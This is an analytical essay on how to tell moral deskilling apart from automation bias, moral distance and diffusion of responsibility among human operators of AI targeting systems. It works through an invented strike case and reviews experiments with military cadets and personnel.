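# Telling moral deskilling apart from automation bias, moral distance and diffusion of responsibility in automated warfare

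## Four problems often treated as one

Automated warfare is the use of software and machines to find, choose or attack targets, work that people once did themselves. Critics make four complaints about the people who remain involved. Operators trust the machine too much (automation bias). They feel little for the people they kill from a distance (moral distance). So many people and machines contribute to each strike that nobody takes responsibility for it (diffusion of responsibility). And operators lose, or never acquire, the ability to judge for themselves when killing is justified (moral deskilling). Writers often make all four complaints together, citing the same incidents. But the problems have different causes, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for another.

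An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A targeting officer works in a command post 300 kilometres from a besieged city. Software has scored the city's residents on their phone records, movements and contacts, and it recommends a strike on a house where it places a mid-level enemy commander. It gives no warning about civilians. Drone footage from that evening shows several children entering the house and nobody who resembles the commander. The officer could open the footage in a second window on her screen, but she doesn't. An analyst has already forwarded the target, a legal adviser has cleared that category of target, and a general has set the score above which a target goes forward. The officer has approved recommendations like this one for three years, and she approves this one after about fifteen seconds. The software has the wrong house because the commander gave his old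 phone to a cousin, and the strike kills seven members of one family.

This is a wrongful approval because the officer should have refused the strike, and the evidence for refusing it was one click away. Why did she not look at it?

### Four explanations of the closed window

If the answer is automation bias, the fault lies in the officer's decision to rely on the recommendation instead of checking it, and to rely on it more than its accuracy warranted. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, quotes a looser definition from the researcher Ingvild Bode that leaves out the second condition. On her definition, automation bias means trusting automated outputs more than one's own deliberation, which would make anyone who prefers a calculator to mental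 arithmetic biased. To call the officer biased, a critic needs some idea of how often the software is wrong and what the officer would have given up by looking at the footage.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues divide the errors produced by automation bias into commission errors, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. The officer may have made both with one click. She accepted a false identification, and she took the absence of a warning about civilians to mean there were none.

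Moral distance is a weakening of concern for the victims. On this explanation, the officer left the window closed because whatever it showed would not have mattered much to her. Several kinds of separation can weaken concern. Hers is physical (the 300 kilometres), and it may also be social (she knows nobody from the city), procedural (her task ends with the click, and somebody else counts the dead) and technical (a household appears to her as a score and an address). A morally distant officer could open the footage, count the children correctly and approve the strike anyway, without deferring to the machine at all. Physical distance does not always weaken concern, however. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on people who work with swarms of robots in crises, includes a warning that the intimacy of watching victims through a screen can add to the moral weight an operator feels.

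Diffusion of responsibility is a fault in how people assign responsibility among themselves. The officer assumed that the analyst or the legal adviser had watched the footage, or that the software had taken it into account. They may have assumed the same of her. A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, although it seems somebody should be. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a paper on language models in military decisions, credits the idea to Matthias (2004). Either can occur without the other. There is diffusion without a gap if an inquiry finds that the officer had a plain duty to watch the footage, however lightly she felt it. There may be a gap without diffusion if an operator feels crushing guilt over a malfunction that nobody could have foreseen.

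Finally, moral deskilling is a weak or missing ability to make moral judgments. Opening the window would not have helped this officer. She would have seen the children but failed to notice that they changed the question, or she would have noticed but not known how to weigh their probable deaths against the value of one mid-level commander. Either she lost this ability through lack of practice, or she joined after the software arrived and never developed it.

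In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Vallor (2013) treats moral skill as practical moral knowledge and follows Aristotle in separating it from virtue. Someone may have the skill and still act badly, because they apply it unreliably or do not care enough to apply it. So even a long run of bad approvals does not show that an officer lacks the skill, since she may have it and not be using it.

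Nothing in the scene settles which explanation is right, and more than one could be true of the same fifteen seconds.

### What the human still decides

The software in the scene is a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a human to approve. Blanchard and Bruun describe militaries using, or preparing to use, such tools across most of the targeting process, from drawing up target lists to assessing the damage afterwards. An autonomous weapon has a narrower function. Once someone activates it, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human input. It need not involve AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, the attack follows unless something stops it, whereas a person still has to believe a decision-support system's mistake and act on it before it causes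 harm.

People usually describe human control of weapons in terms of a "loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the American military's definitions. With a human *in* the loop, a weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can engage by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With the human *out of* the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention. American policy does not prohibit weapons of this last kind. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the US government has described as deliberately flexible. No treaty defines those levels more precisely. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that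 the states that met in Geneva in November 2026 could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

The labels describe how a unit uses a system at least as much as how engineers built it. The American Patriot missile battery has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the battery engages by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discusses the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, has marketed with an operator "on the loop", though Anduril's chief executive described a practice in which the operator makes the final call on every engagement. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues for dropping "loop" terms for autonomous weapons because they falsely imply continuous human oversight.

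Our officer is formally in the loop, but the four complaints are about whether she is in it in any useful sense. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, sums up an older worry in the research literature that time pressure and complexity can make human oversight more formal than meaningful. Blanchard and Bruun go further, arguing that if operators passively approve whatever a decision-support system recommends, the system becomes a de facto autonomous weapon.

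The kind of control also changes where each problem can arise. With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody is asked about individual strikes, so deference has to happen earlier, when a commander trusts the weapon enough to switch it on. Greater autonomy also leaves officers less practice in exercising judgment. An officer who watches for malfunctions has fewer chances to exercise it than one who approves each target, whether or not the latter takes them.

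### How the four run together in print

The introduction to Vallor's paper lists two debates already under way, one about accountability for the acts of autonomous machines and one about the "moral disengagement" of soldiers, and presents deskilling as a separate problem that both have missed. Later she answers the objection that there is no need to worry about soldiers losing the skill of deciding, because the Pentagon had just promised, in 2012, that humans would keep control over lethal force. Part of her reply is that automation bias leads people to trust a computer's judgment over their own, so the promise "may seem less meaningful".

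That is a fair point about vetoes, but it concerns deference, and an officer who rubber-stamps a recommendation may still be fully able to judge it. Automation bias can contribute to the deskilling Vallor describes, because an officer who always defers gets no practice, and without practice her skill may decay. Vallor separates the two problems a few pages later, when she explicitly sets automation bias aside in discussing cyber-defence. She asks how a supervisor could ever become qualified to overrule a machine in a profession where humans no longer make the kind of decision under review, a question that would remain even if nobody deferred to a computer.

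She also mentions that some systems give operators only a fraction of a second to veto. Operators with no time to check can't form their own judgment, so they aren't choosing the machine's over it, though people easily mistake this for deference. The officer's fifteen seconds are therefore ambiguous, because they could reflect her own habit or a quota that the general imposed.

Dobos and colleagues link the problems in a chain in what they call the pessimistic story about battlefield AI. In this story, operators over-rely on a decision-support system, partly through automation bias and partly through "moral buffering", the comfort of deferring to a machine so that accountability "feels more dispersed". Over-reliance leads to bad decisions. If it happens often enough, it also erodes operators' capacity for moral reflection, and they then have no choice but to rely on the machine.

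This causal hypothesis is coherent and may be true, but each step needs its own evidence, and the first can fail. In the same team's experiment with officer cadets, labels that imitated an AI system made no detectable difference to whether the cadets fired. The last step can also change whether the first counts as a bias. If an officer cannot judge a strike, her reliance on software that is more accurate than she is may be warranted. That reliance would then be a symptom of deskilling, and training her to be more sceptical of the software could make her decisions worse.

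The most compressed version is Güneysu's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, which reads the conduct of Israeli forces in Gaza as an early sign of moral deskilling. It combines reports of soldiers approving machine-generated targets in seconds, the distance that technological superiority creates, an army culture with tough rules of engagement for encounters with civilians, and soldiers who mocked the dead. Deference or orders to hurry would also be expected to produce quick approvals. The mockery looks more like an attitude to the victims than an inability to judge. Deskilling might explain either behaviour, but neither measures skill.

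People mix the problems even more readily in speech. Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons reduce moral agency and devalue human life*, a report on an April 2024 conference in Vienna, includes a warning from the researcher Neil Renic that operators lose both the capacity and the inclination to question such systems. Losing the capacity would be deskilling, but losing the inclination could be deference, indifference or a sense that questioning is somebody else's job. The problems are also mixed in the academic literature. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) places automation bias among the mechanisms under its heading of moral deskilling, and describes a literature with far more conceptual and narrative reviews than measurement.

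### A first sorting

The table describes the four problems as critics usually present them. The fourth column covers a version of the scene in which the officer gets the same file and footage but no recommendation.

| Problem | What is at fault | When it usually appears | Does it vanish when the machine goes? | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | A decision: relying in place of checking | At the moment of approval, possibly from the first day of use | Largely, since there is no advice left to defer to | The same person's decisions with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice |
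| Moral distance | An attitude to the people affected | During the act, while the separation lasts | Only as far as the machine caused the separation; the 300 kilometres remain | Decisions on identical facts and advice, with the separation from the victims varied |
| Diffusion of responsibility | An assignment of responsibility | When people divide the task, when they act, and when others look for someone to answer for it | In part: the machine's share goes, but the analyst, the adviser and the general remain | Felt responsibility and checking as the number of sharers changes; for gaps, the orders, duties and records |
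| Moral deskilling | A capacity | After a long loss of practice | No: taking the machine away exposes it | An unaided test, compared with earlier results or with people who kept practising |

The fourth column is the most useful for telling the problems apart. If the officer refuses the strike once the recommendation is gone, she could judge this kind of case all along, and deference becomes the most likely explanation. If she still approves it, automation bias cannot fully explain her decision. That result alone does not establish deskilling, because she may never have been good at such judgments, for reasons unrelated to the software. Vallor grants that not every commanding officer has this kind of moral knowledge, or has even had enough exposure to the practices that build it. Showing that the officer lost the skill requires a record of what she could do before, while showing that she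 failed to acquire it requires a comparison with people who trained without the machine.

### Why timing does not sort them

Each of the four problems can depart from the simple timeline that the third column suggests. On that timeline, automation bias and moral distance are immediate effects, diffusion of responsibility makes harm hard to attribute afterward, and moral deskilling is a long-term loss.

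Deference to a system can grow with use. Güneysu expects soldiers to over-trust autonomous weapons especially after a series of successful operations. Some increase in trust after success is reasonable, but it becomes bias when it exceeds what the system's record supports. If an officer's wrongful approvals rose over three years, the graph would look the same whether she was over-trusting the system or losing her skill. An unaided test could distinguish the two, because an over-trusting officer would still refuse a wrongful strike when she read the file alone.

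Indifference that begins with remoteness can become a habit. Güneysu draws on Herbert Kelman's 1973 account of how people come to take part in sanctioned massacres. One of Kelman's conditions was routinisation, in which killing becomes a series of mechanical steps that leave little occasion for moral questions. Suppose the officer remains indifferent after moving to a checkpoint, where she meets civilians face to face and has no software to advise her. She would do badly there, as a deskilled officer would, so removing the software's recommendation does not distinguish the two cases. It might help to ask her to assess a strike that somebody else approved. If she can explain exactly why it was wrong but is unmoved by it, she has lost her concern rather than her moral knowledge.

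Diffusion of responsibility occurs both before and after a strike. In the moral buffering that Dobos and colleagues describe, deferring to the system offers operators protection from the guilt they might feel later, so the feeling of shared responsibility helps cause them to approve the strike. Who should answer for the deaths afterwards does not depend on what anyone felt. Blanchard and Bruun attribute the difficulty of settling that question to "many hands", meaning the designers, developers and users who all shaped the system's behaviour, and to software whose outputs are hard to explain.

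Deskilling need not be slow either. Güneysu notes that where a machine has taken over the judgments, new recruits train only to the lower standard that remains. A lieutenant who joins the officer's unit this year lacks the skill on her first shift. A researcher who tracked her for a decade would find no decline, because she never had the skill.

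## Checking whether the operator defers to the machine

An operator shows automation bias when she could have judged correctly but, because she relies on a machine, acts on its wrong advice or misses something it did not flag. To establish that about the officer who approved the strike on the house, an investigator would need four facts:

1. The software's recommendation was wrong, or the software gave no warning when it should have.
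2. Evidence of the mistake was within the officer's reach.
3. She had the time, the authority and the ability to use that evidence.
4. She would have refused the strike if the software had recommended nothing.

The story supplies only the first two. It was the wrong house, and the footage was one click away.

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, largely by studying pilots. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a simulator study that Mosier and others published in 1992, in which a checklist advised pilots to shut down the wrong engine during an engine fire. Among pilots with an automated checklist, 75% complied, although their cockpit instruments contradicted it, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. So perhaps a quarter of the pilots would have made the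 error without automation, and the evidence for automation bias is the difference of 50 percentage points. Mosier's team later defined the bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

Jovchevski and colleagues define automation bias as requiring evidence that contradicts the machine. A pilot who follows a navigation instruction may be biased only if there is a visible discrepancy on the instruments. They also distinguish a weak form, in which people follow the machine without consulting the evidence, from a strong form, in which they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. If the officer deferred at all, hers was the weak form. It would have been the strong form if she had opened the footage, seen the children, and approved the strike because she assumed the software had information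 she lacked.

The two forms may have different causes. In Skitka's experiments, a belief that computers make better decisions strongly predicted compliance when the contradicting information was in plain view. When people had to work to find that information, their attention and effort mattered much more than the belief. An officer who never opens the window may be saving herself trouble without particularly trusting the software.

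### Why agreement and speed prove little

Suppose the software is right about 95 strikes in every 100. An officer who studies every file and never makes a mistake will agree with it 95 times, and an officer who studies nothing will agree 100 times. An inspector who sees only that an officer agreed 97% of the time cannot tell which of the two that officer is more like. This gets harder as the software improves, because the two rates move closer together. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, warns that people who merely comply with an accurate system can appear to be relying on it well. It favours defining appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

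In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed correct AI advice more often when the advice was more detailed and came with explanations (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%), but they overrode incorrect advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). They had become more willing to follow the AI but hardly any better at telling when they should. Their overall score still rose from 61.8% to 66.9% because the AI was right more often than wrong.

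Those percentages imply that the AI was right in about three cases out of four. Someone who followed it blindly would have scored about 75%, better than the participants did under any condition. For people who are less accurate than the AI, deferring is sensible, even though they will sometimes follow wrong advice. So one such error does not prove bias, even when the advice clearly caused it.

Whether the officer's reliance was warranted also depends on how long checking would have taken and how many mistakes it would have caught. Suppose that 5% of the recommendations are wrong and that the footage would reveal four out of five of those mistakes. She would then prevent one wrongful strike for every 25 files she checked. At two minutes a file, she could save a household with 50 minutes' work. The software's 95% accuracy would be a weak reason to skip the check. The answer might be different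 for a crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile, or for an officer whose footage was so poor that it almost never revealed a mistake.

Short review times are no better as evidence. Fifteen seconds may be enough for an easy case, and an officer who spends ten minutes looking only for reasons to agree is still deferring. If an officer had no time to check, the third condition isn't met. Operators reportedly approved targets from the Israeli system Lavender within seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues reject the claim that this shows automation bias, to the extent that the operators had no reasonable chance to verify the targets. They would call such approvals wrongful use of the system.

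To check whether an operator defers to the machine, researchers need to estimate what she would have decided alone, which they can do by asking for her answer before she sees the machine's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) separates the *agreement fraction*, how often people end up agreeing with the AI, from the *switch fraction*, how often they adopt its advice after first disagreeing. Agreement is weak evidence of reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start. For numerical judgments, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a measure called *weight of advice*. If an officer first expects two civilian deaths, the software predicts ten and she revises her estimate to six, she has moved halfway toward the software's figure, a weight of 0.5. Neither measure shows whether changing her answer was wise, so researchers must also count responses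 to right and wrong advice separately.

The alternative is to compare people who received advice with similar people who received none. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses several datasets, uses the answers participants gave before seeing the advice, where these exist, and otherwise infers acceptance from a control group. Asking for a first answer makes participants form their own judgement, a step a deferential officer might skip. Using a control group doesn't change the normal routine, but it shows only how many people the advice misled, not which ones.

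### West Point cadets and wrong advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used the first method. They tested 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022. To match the cadets, they included only members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university.

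Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured. After giving a first answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and was right or wrong at random. In a ninth condition, participants received no recommendation. The researchers measured automation bias using only the AI's advice in the five easier timed rounds, because the obscured features in the harder ones could make the advice impossible to check.

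| What happened | Rounds counted | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong (516 for cadets, 1,592 for the public) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong advice, as estimated by a regression | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice only (870 for both groups together) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong | 44.4% | 45.1% |

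The first two rows differ mainly in their denominators. The first row counts all rounds, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and nobody could follow wrong advice. Cadets switched to wrong advice 20 times, which is 3.9% of their 516 rounds but 7.8% of half of them, close to the regression's 8.3%. The public's 143 switches are 9.0% of all their rounds and about 18% of half. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Its 95% confidence intervals run from 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and from 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so the gap between the two groups is unlikely to be chance.

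The third row is meant to measure algorithm aversion, but it does so poorly. If about 258 of the cadets' rounds had right advice, their 229 "rejections" amount to 89% of those rounds. Yet the cadets had been right in 77% of their practice rounds, so in many of these cases their first answer was presumably correct and matched the AI's advice, which left them no reason to switch. The count appears to include those cases as rejections. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer. Even so, they conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, which the figures do not support.

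The difference in how often the two groups followed wrong advice is more robust, but it may partly reflect skill at the task. The public scored only 52% in practice, where guessing would give about 50%. A person who is guessing has little reason to prefer her own answer to the advice of a system that has "undergone extensive testing". Many of these switches therefore fail the third condition of the test set out above, because the participant may not have been able to judge the aircraft correctly. The cadets' own judgments were better, so they had more reason to keep them. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure ability only roughly.

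It is also unclear whether the participants were deferring to a machine in particular, because neither group switched significantly more often for the algorithm than for the human analyst. The cadets did switch nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it was reasonable given what the cadets had been told. But in the experiment, advisers described as extensively tested were wrong as often as untested ones.

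Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' resistance, but say they cannot prove it. Their regression does not directly support the AI explanation, because participants' knowledge and experience of AI did not predict their errors. The three years between the two surveys also complicate the interpretation, since AI tools became much more familiar in that time. The researchers reply that identifying the aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true, but such knowledge may still affect how readily people trust an algorithm's advice about the task.

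The design could not detect omission errors. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation, so the experiment had no equivalent of the officer who sees no warning about civilians and assumes there are none. It was also poorly suited to detecting the weak form of automation bias, because everyone had to look at the aircraft and commit to an answer before the advice arrived. The low rate among cadets is good evidence that they seldom give up a judgment they have already made. It is weaker evidence about whether they would form their own judgment if the recommendation came first, as it does in the command post.

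Serving officers may not do better than cadets. Jovchevski and colleagues cite one study in which wrong AI advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, and another in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than novices.

### Israeli personnel and the source of a recommendation

The largest military study provides evidence against automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the abstract as reporting "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*,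 explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on intelligence from human officers than from a decision-support system, but that this gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. He reports no evidence of automation bias, but urges caution because this is a single study.

According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a description of the project, a key question was whether decision-makers would defer more to AI than to human analysts. Comparing approval rates by source is a good way to answer that. If the two sources supply equally good information and people trust the machine less, that is algorithm aversion in one of its usual senses. But the comparison can't show how often people accept wrong advice. Consider some invented results for 100 proposed strikes, of which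 80 are justified and 20 are not:

| Who recommends the strike | Justified strikes approved (of 80) | Wrongful strikes approved (of 20) | All approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| A human analyst | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| The software | 68 | 12 | 80 |

Approvals are ten points lower for the software than for the analyst, which looks like aversion, but the software's recommendations have also tripled wrongful approvals, from 4 to 12. These officers trust the software too much, even though they trust it less than a colleague. Someone who saw only the last two totals would find the aversion and miss the automation bias. To find both, a study needs some recommendations that are known to be wrong and a condition with no recommendation.

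The Israeli result, from more than 2,000 military participants using a realistic interface, is strong evidence against the common claim that soldiers defer to a machine *because* it is a machine. It doesn't show whether the same people approve too many bad strikes no matter who or what recommends them.

The finding about collateral damage is also ambiguous. Extra reluctance to approve a machine's strike when many civilians might die could be unjustified prejudice against the software or sensible caution that happens to prevent wrongful strikes. When more information closed the gap between the two sources, participants may have become better at judging the software's recommendations, or only more comfortable with them. The abstract describes the result as "more thoughtful evaluations", but an approval rate alone would not establish that, as the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows.

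Algorithm aversion can also be dangerous. When software correctly identifies a target as civilian, an officer who distrusts it may kill people whom a more deferential officer would have spared. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their system's correct identification.

### Australian cadets and the labels on the screen

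The third study did include correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, recruited 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played a gunner at a remote weapon, protecting colleagues 500 metres away, and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In half of them a stranger came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, and in the other half a stranger walked past with a gun or a phone. The cadets aimed and fired with a mouse, under orders to shoot only after a "positive identification of hostile intent". The advice appeared on some of the clips as labels like those of a commercial image-recognition system.

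The first 54 cadets saw clear footage. When the labels made no difference, the researchers suspected that the scenes were too easy to read, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 cadets. The labels still had no statistically significant effect.

| Footage | Correct labels | No labels | Incorrect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (54 cadets) | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred (27 cadets) | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

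The table shows the share of correct decisions. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report these figures for the cabin scene alone, but they average to the totals for both scenes. If wrong labels had misled the cadets, the last column should be well below the middle one. It is 2.3 percentage points lower with clear footage and 5.5 points higher with blurred footage.

With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. Each percentage in the table rests on roughly 216 decisions for clear footage and 108 for blurred. Assuming for simplicity that every decision was independent, the experiment had the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference only if wrong labels changed accuracy by about 11 points with clear footage, or about 18 with blurred. If wrong labels lowered the cadets' accuracy by 8 points, roughly the rate at which wrong advice swayed the cadets at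 West Point, the chance of detecting the effect would have been about 50% with clear footage and 25% with blurred. The null result makes a very large effect unlikely, such as the 50-point difference among the pilots, but it does not contradict the West Point result.

The analysis also pools two different mistakes. A cadet who trusts a wrong label may kill someone harmless if a camera is labelled as a rifle, or hold fire against a real threat if a rifle is labelled as a camera. Only the first mistake could produce a wrongful approval. The statistical models estimate a single effect of labels on correct decisions of both kinds, so they cannot show whether wrong labels made wrongful shootings in particular more likely.

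There were many wrongful shootings. In the cabin scene with clear footage, wrong labels and a stranger in military clothing, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% when he carried a rifle but only 32% when he carried a camera, meaning that cadets usually shot the man with the camera. The researchers blame the camera's unusual shape, which seems right, since the labels had little to do with these errors. They also describe the cadets as hesitant to pull the trigger, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. A strike on the wrong person can appear to be caused by a misleading machine when the operator has misread the scene himself.

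Dobos and colleagues suggest that the labels mattered so little because people generally trust their own eyes over second-hand information, and they note that the briefing warned participants that labels could be wrong. Many cadets also said they stopped trusting the labels after the first error they noticed. In this design a label was as likely to be wrong as right, so a well-calibrated person would ignore the labels. Doing so isn't algorithm aversion, though Dobos and colleagues raise the possibility of under-reliance.

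The West Point advice was also right only about half the time, and this low accuracy probably made people in both studies less likely to defer than they would be with a good system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row has much more reason to trust the software than a cadet who has just watched it call a phone a gun. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues propose labels that are right 80% of the time for future experiments. That would help, though users may not become complacent unless the system is right more often than that, and a study would then need many more trials to collect enough errors.

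The labels also only named objects, while the software in the command post recommends a strike. According to research that Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, automation bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis.

Together, the three studies count against the claim that soldiers inevitably rubber-stamp what a machine tells them. But none of them tested the situation critics worry about most, in which military personnel receive a long run of accurate recommendations to strike and then a wrong one that they could have caught by looking.

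### Orders to accept and options that never appear

Some cases that resemble automation bias result from decisions made by someone other than the operator. For example, the general might order officers to approve every target above a certain score unless they find a clear legal objection, and expect 200 decisions in a shift. An officer might then leave the footage unopened because of the order. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a separate problem because, if standard procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision high in the organisation, whatever the operator's own inclinations. One could test for this by lifting the order, allowing enough time, and seeing whether the officer starts opening the footage. If she does, she was obeying the order when she gave her earlier approvals.

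Such an order might itself come from automation bias. Perhaps the general had test results showing that the software often confuses relatives who share phones, but never read them. The same four conditions then apply to the general's decision, with the test results in place of the drone footage. Or he may have read them and accepted the errors for the sake of speed. In that case he didn't defer to the machine, and the objection is to his values.

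Approving more targets can lead to more bad strikes even if nobody's judgment gets worse. Shereshevsky considers volume a deeper risk than automation bias, though he is mainly concerned with lawful strikes. His example compares a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year with a system that generates 50 a day. If officers wrongly approved 2% of targets in both cases, and the system ran all year, wrongful approvals would rise from 2 a year to 365. An investigator who looked only at the total might conclude that officers had stopped thinking, even though their error rate had not changed.

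The other lookalike occurs when AI systems filter out possible targets and interpretations before a commander sees them. Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes this in *The Triage Trap* and insists that it isn't automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, the system presents only one target, so the commander has nothing to weigh it against.

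The test's second condition fails. Now suppose the software has judged the drone footage irrelevant and removed it from the file. The officer reads everything she has, finds nothing wrong and approves the strike. She may be as careful and sceptical as she should be. To detect the omission, an investigator would compare her file with everything the system held, then give the complete material to officers who had not seen the case. If they refuse the strike, and others who see only the filtered file approve it, the filter explains the error.

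The boundary with omission errors is less clear than Talbert suggests. He recalls a training exercise in which an AI system monitoring hotel cameras failed to track a man leaving by a side exit, because he had lowered his head and put on a simple disguise. The system gave that camera's feed a low priority. Later, another sensor indicated that the man might have left, and an analyst rewound the footage, which had been available all along, and recognised his uneven walk. If the analyst had ignored the second sensor because the system had raised no alert, that would have been an omission error. But the analyst had no reason to search the footage before then, so it would be harsh to call the earlier inaction a bias.

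Much therefore depends on how much searching one can reasonably expect of an operator. One click is little to ask when the file lists footage. If the footage is one of 400 feeds that the software has ranked as unimportant, nobody could watch them all, and the officer has to rely on the ranking. She might still ask how it works, how often it ranks important footage too low, and whether anyone has checked.

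## Checking whether distance from the target changes the decision

Suppose the software recommends nothing, and the officer watches the footage and knows that the strike would be wrong. If she approves it anyway because a refusal means an hour of paperwork and the people in the house matter little to her, she is not deferring to the software and has not lost the skill to judge the strike.

Moral distance explains the officer's approval of the strike only if some separation from the family weakened her concern for them. She might care just as little about her neighbours, or she might be afraid of the general. To test this, researchers can keep the facts and the machine's advice the same, change only how they present the family, and see whether officers' willingness to strike changes. One group of officers could read that seven people live in the house, four of them children, while another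 group reads the same sentence and also watches the family eat supper.

Both groups have to know about the children. If only the footage revealed them, a drop in approvals might reflect the extra information rather than the effect of seeing faces. The files should also include justified strikes, because footage of a family could make officers reluctant to approve any strike without making them better at refusing the wrong ones.

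### Four kinds of separation

The military psychologist Dave Grossman gave the best-known account of killing at a distance in *On Killing* (1995). He ranked ways of killing by range, from bare hands to bombers, and argued that resistance to killing falls as the range grows. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, repeats Grossman's claim that soldiers almost never refuse to fire from far away but quite often refuse to kill in hand-to-hand combat.

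A bomber crew differs from a soldier with a bayonet in several ways at once, however. The crew cannot see anyone's face, and nobody is about to stab them. *War From Near And Far*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a sociological account in which soldiers perform better at a distance partly because the tension and fear of close combat are so debilitating. Soldiers who fire more readily from far away may therefore be less frightened, rather than less sympathetic. To separate the possible causes, an experiment has to change one at a time:

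| Kind of separation | What to vary for the officer | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Physical range | Whether the house is 3 or 300 kilometres away | The picture on her screen and her own safety |
| Visibility | Whether she sees and hears the family | What she knows about who is inside |
| Social distance | Whether the family seems to be like her own | Their number, ages and legal status |
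| Procedural and technical separation | Whether the file gives names and ages or a target number and a score | The evidence, and how many people share the decision |

The philosopher Coeckelbergh (2013), in *Drones, information technology, and distance*, concentrates on the second and fourth. He argues that drone pilots find it easier to fire when a person appears to them as data or as a dot on a screen. He traces part of the problem to ignorance, drawing on Aristotle's view that people are fully responsible only if they know what they are doing. But ignorance is a different fault from indifference, because a pilot who doesn't know that the dot is a child may be horrified to learn it, while an indifferent pilot would fire even if he knew.

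Cummings, an engineer, calls an interface a "moral buffer" when it lets people distance themselves ethically from what they do through it. One of her examples is a military tool for planning strikes whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She suggests that such an innocuous picture could make planners feel more detached from the deaths they are planning. That is plausible, but she reports no experiment in which planners used the tool with and without the dog.

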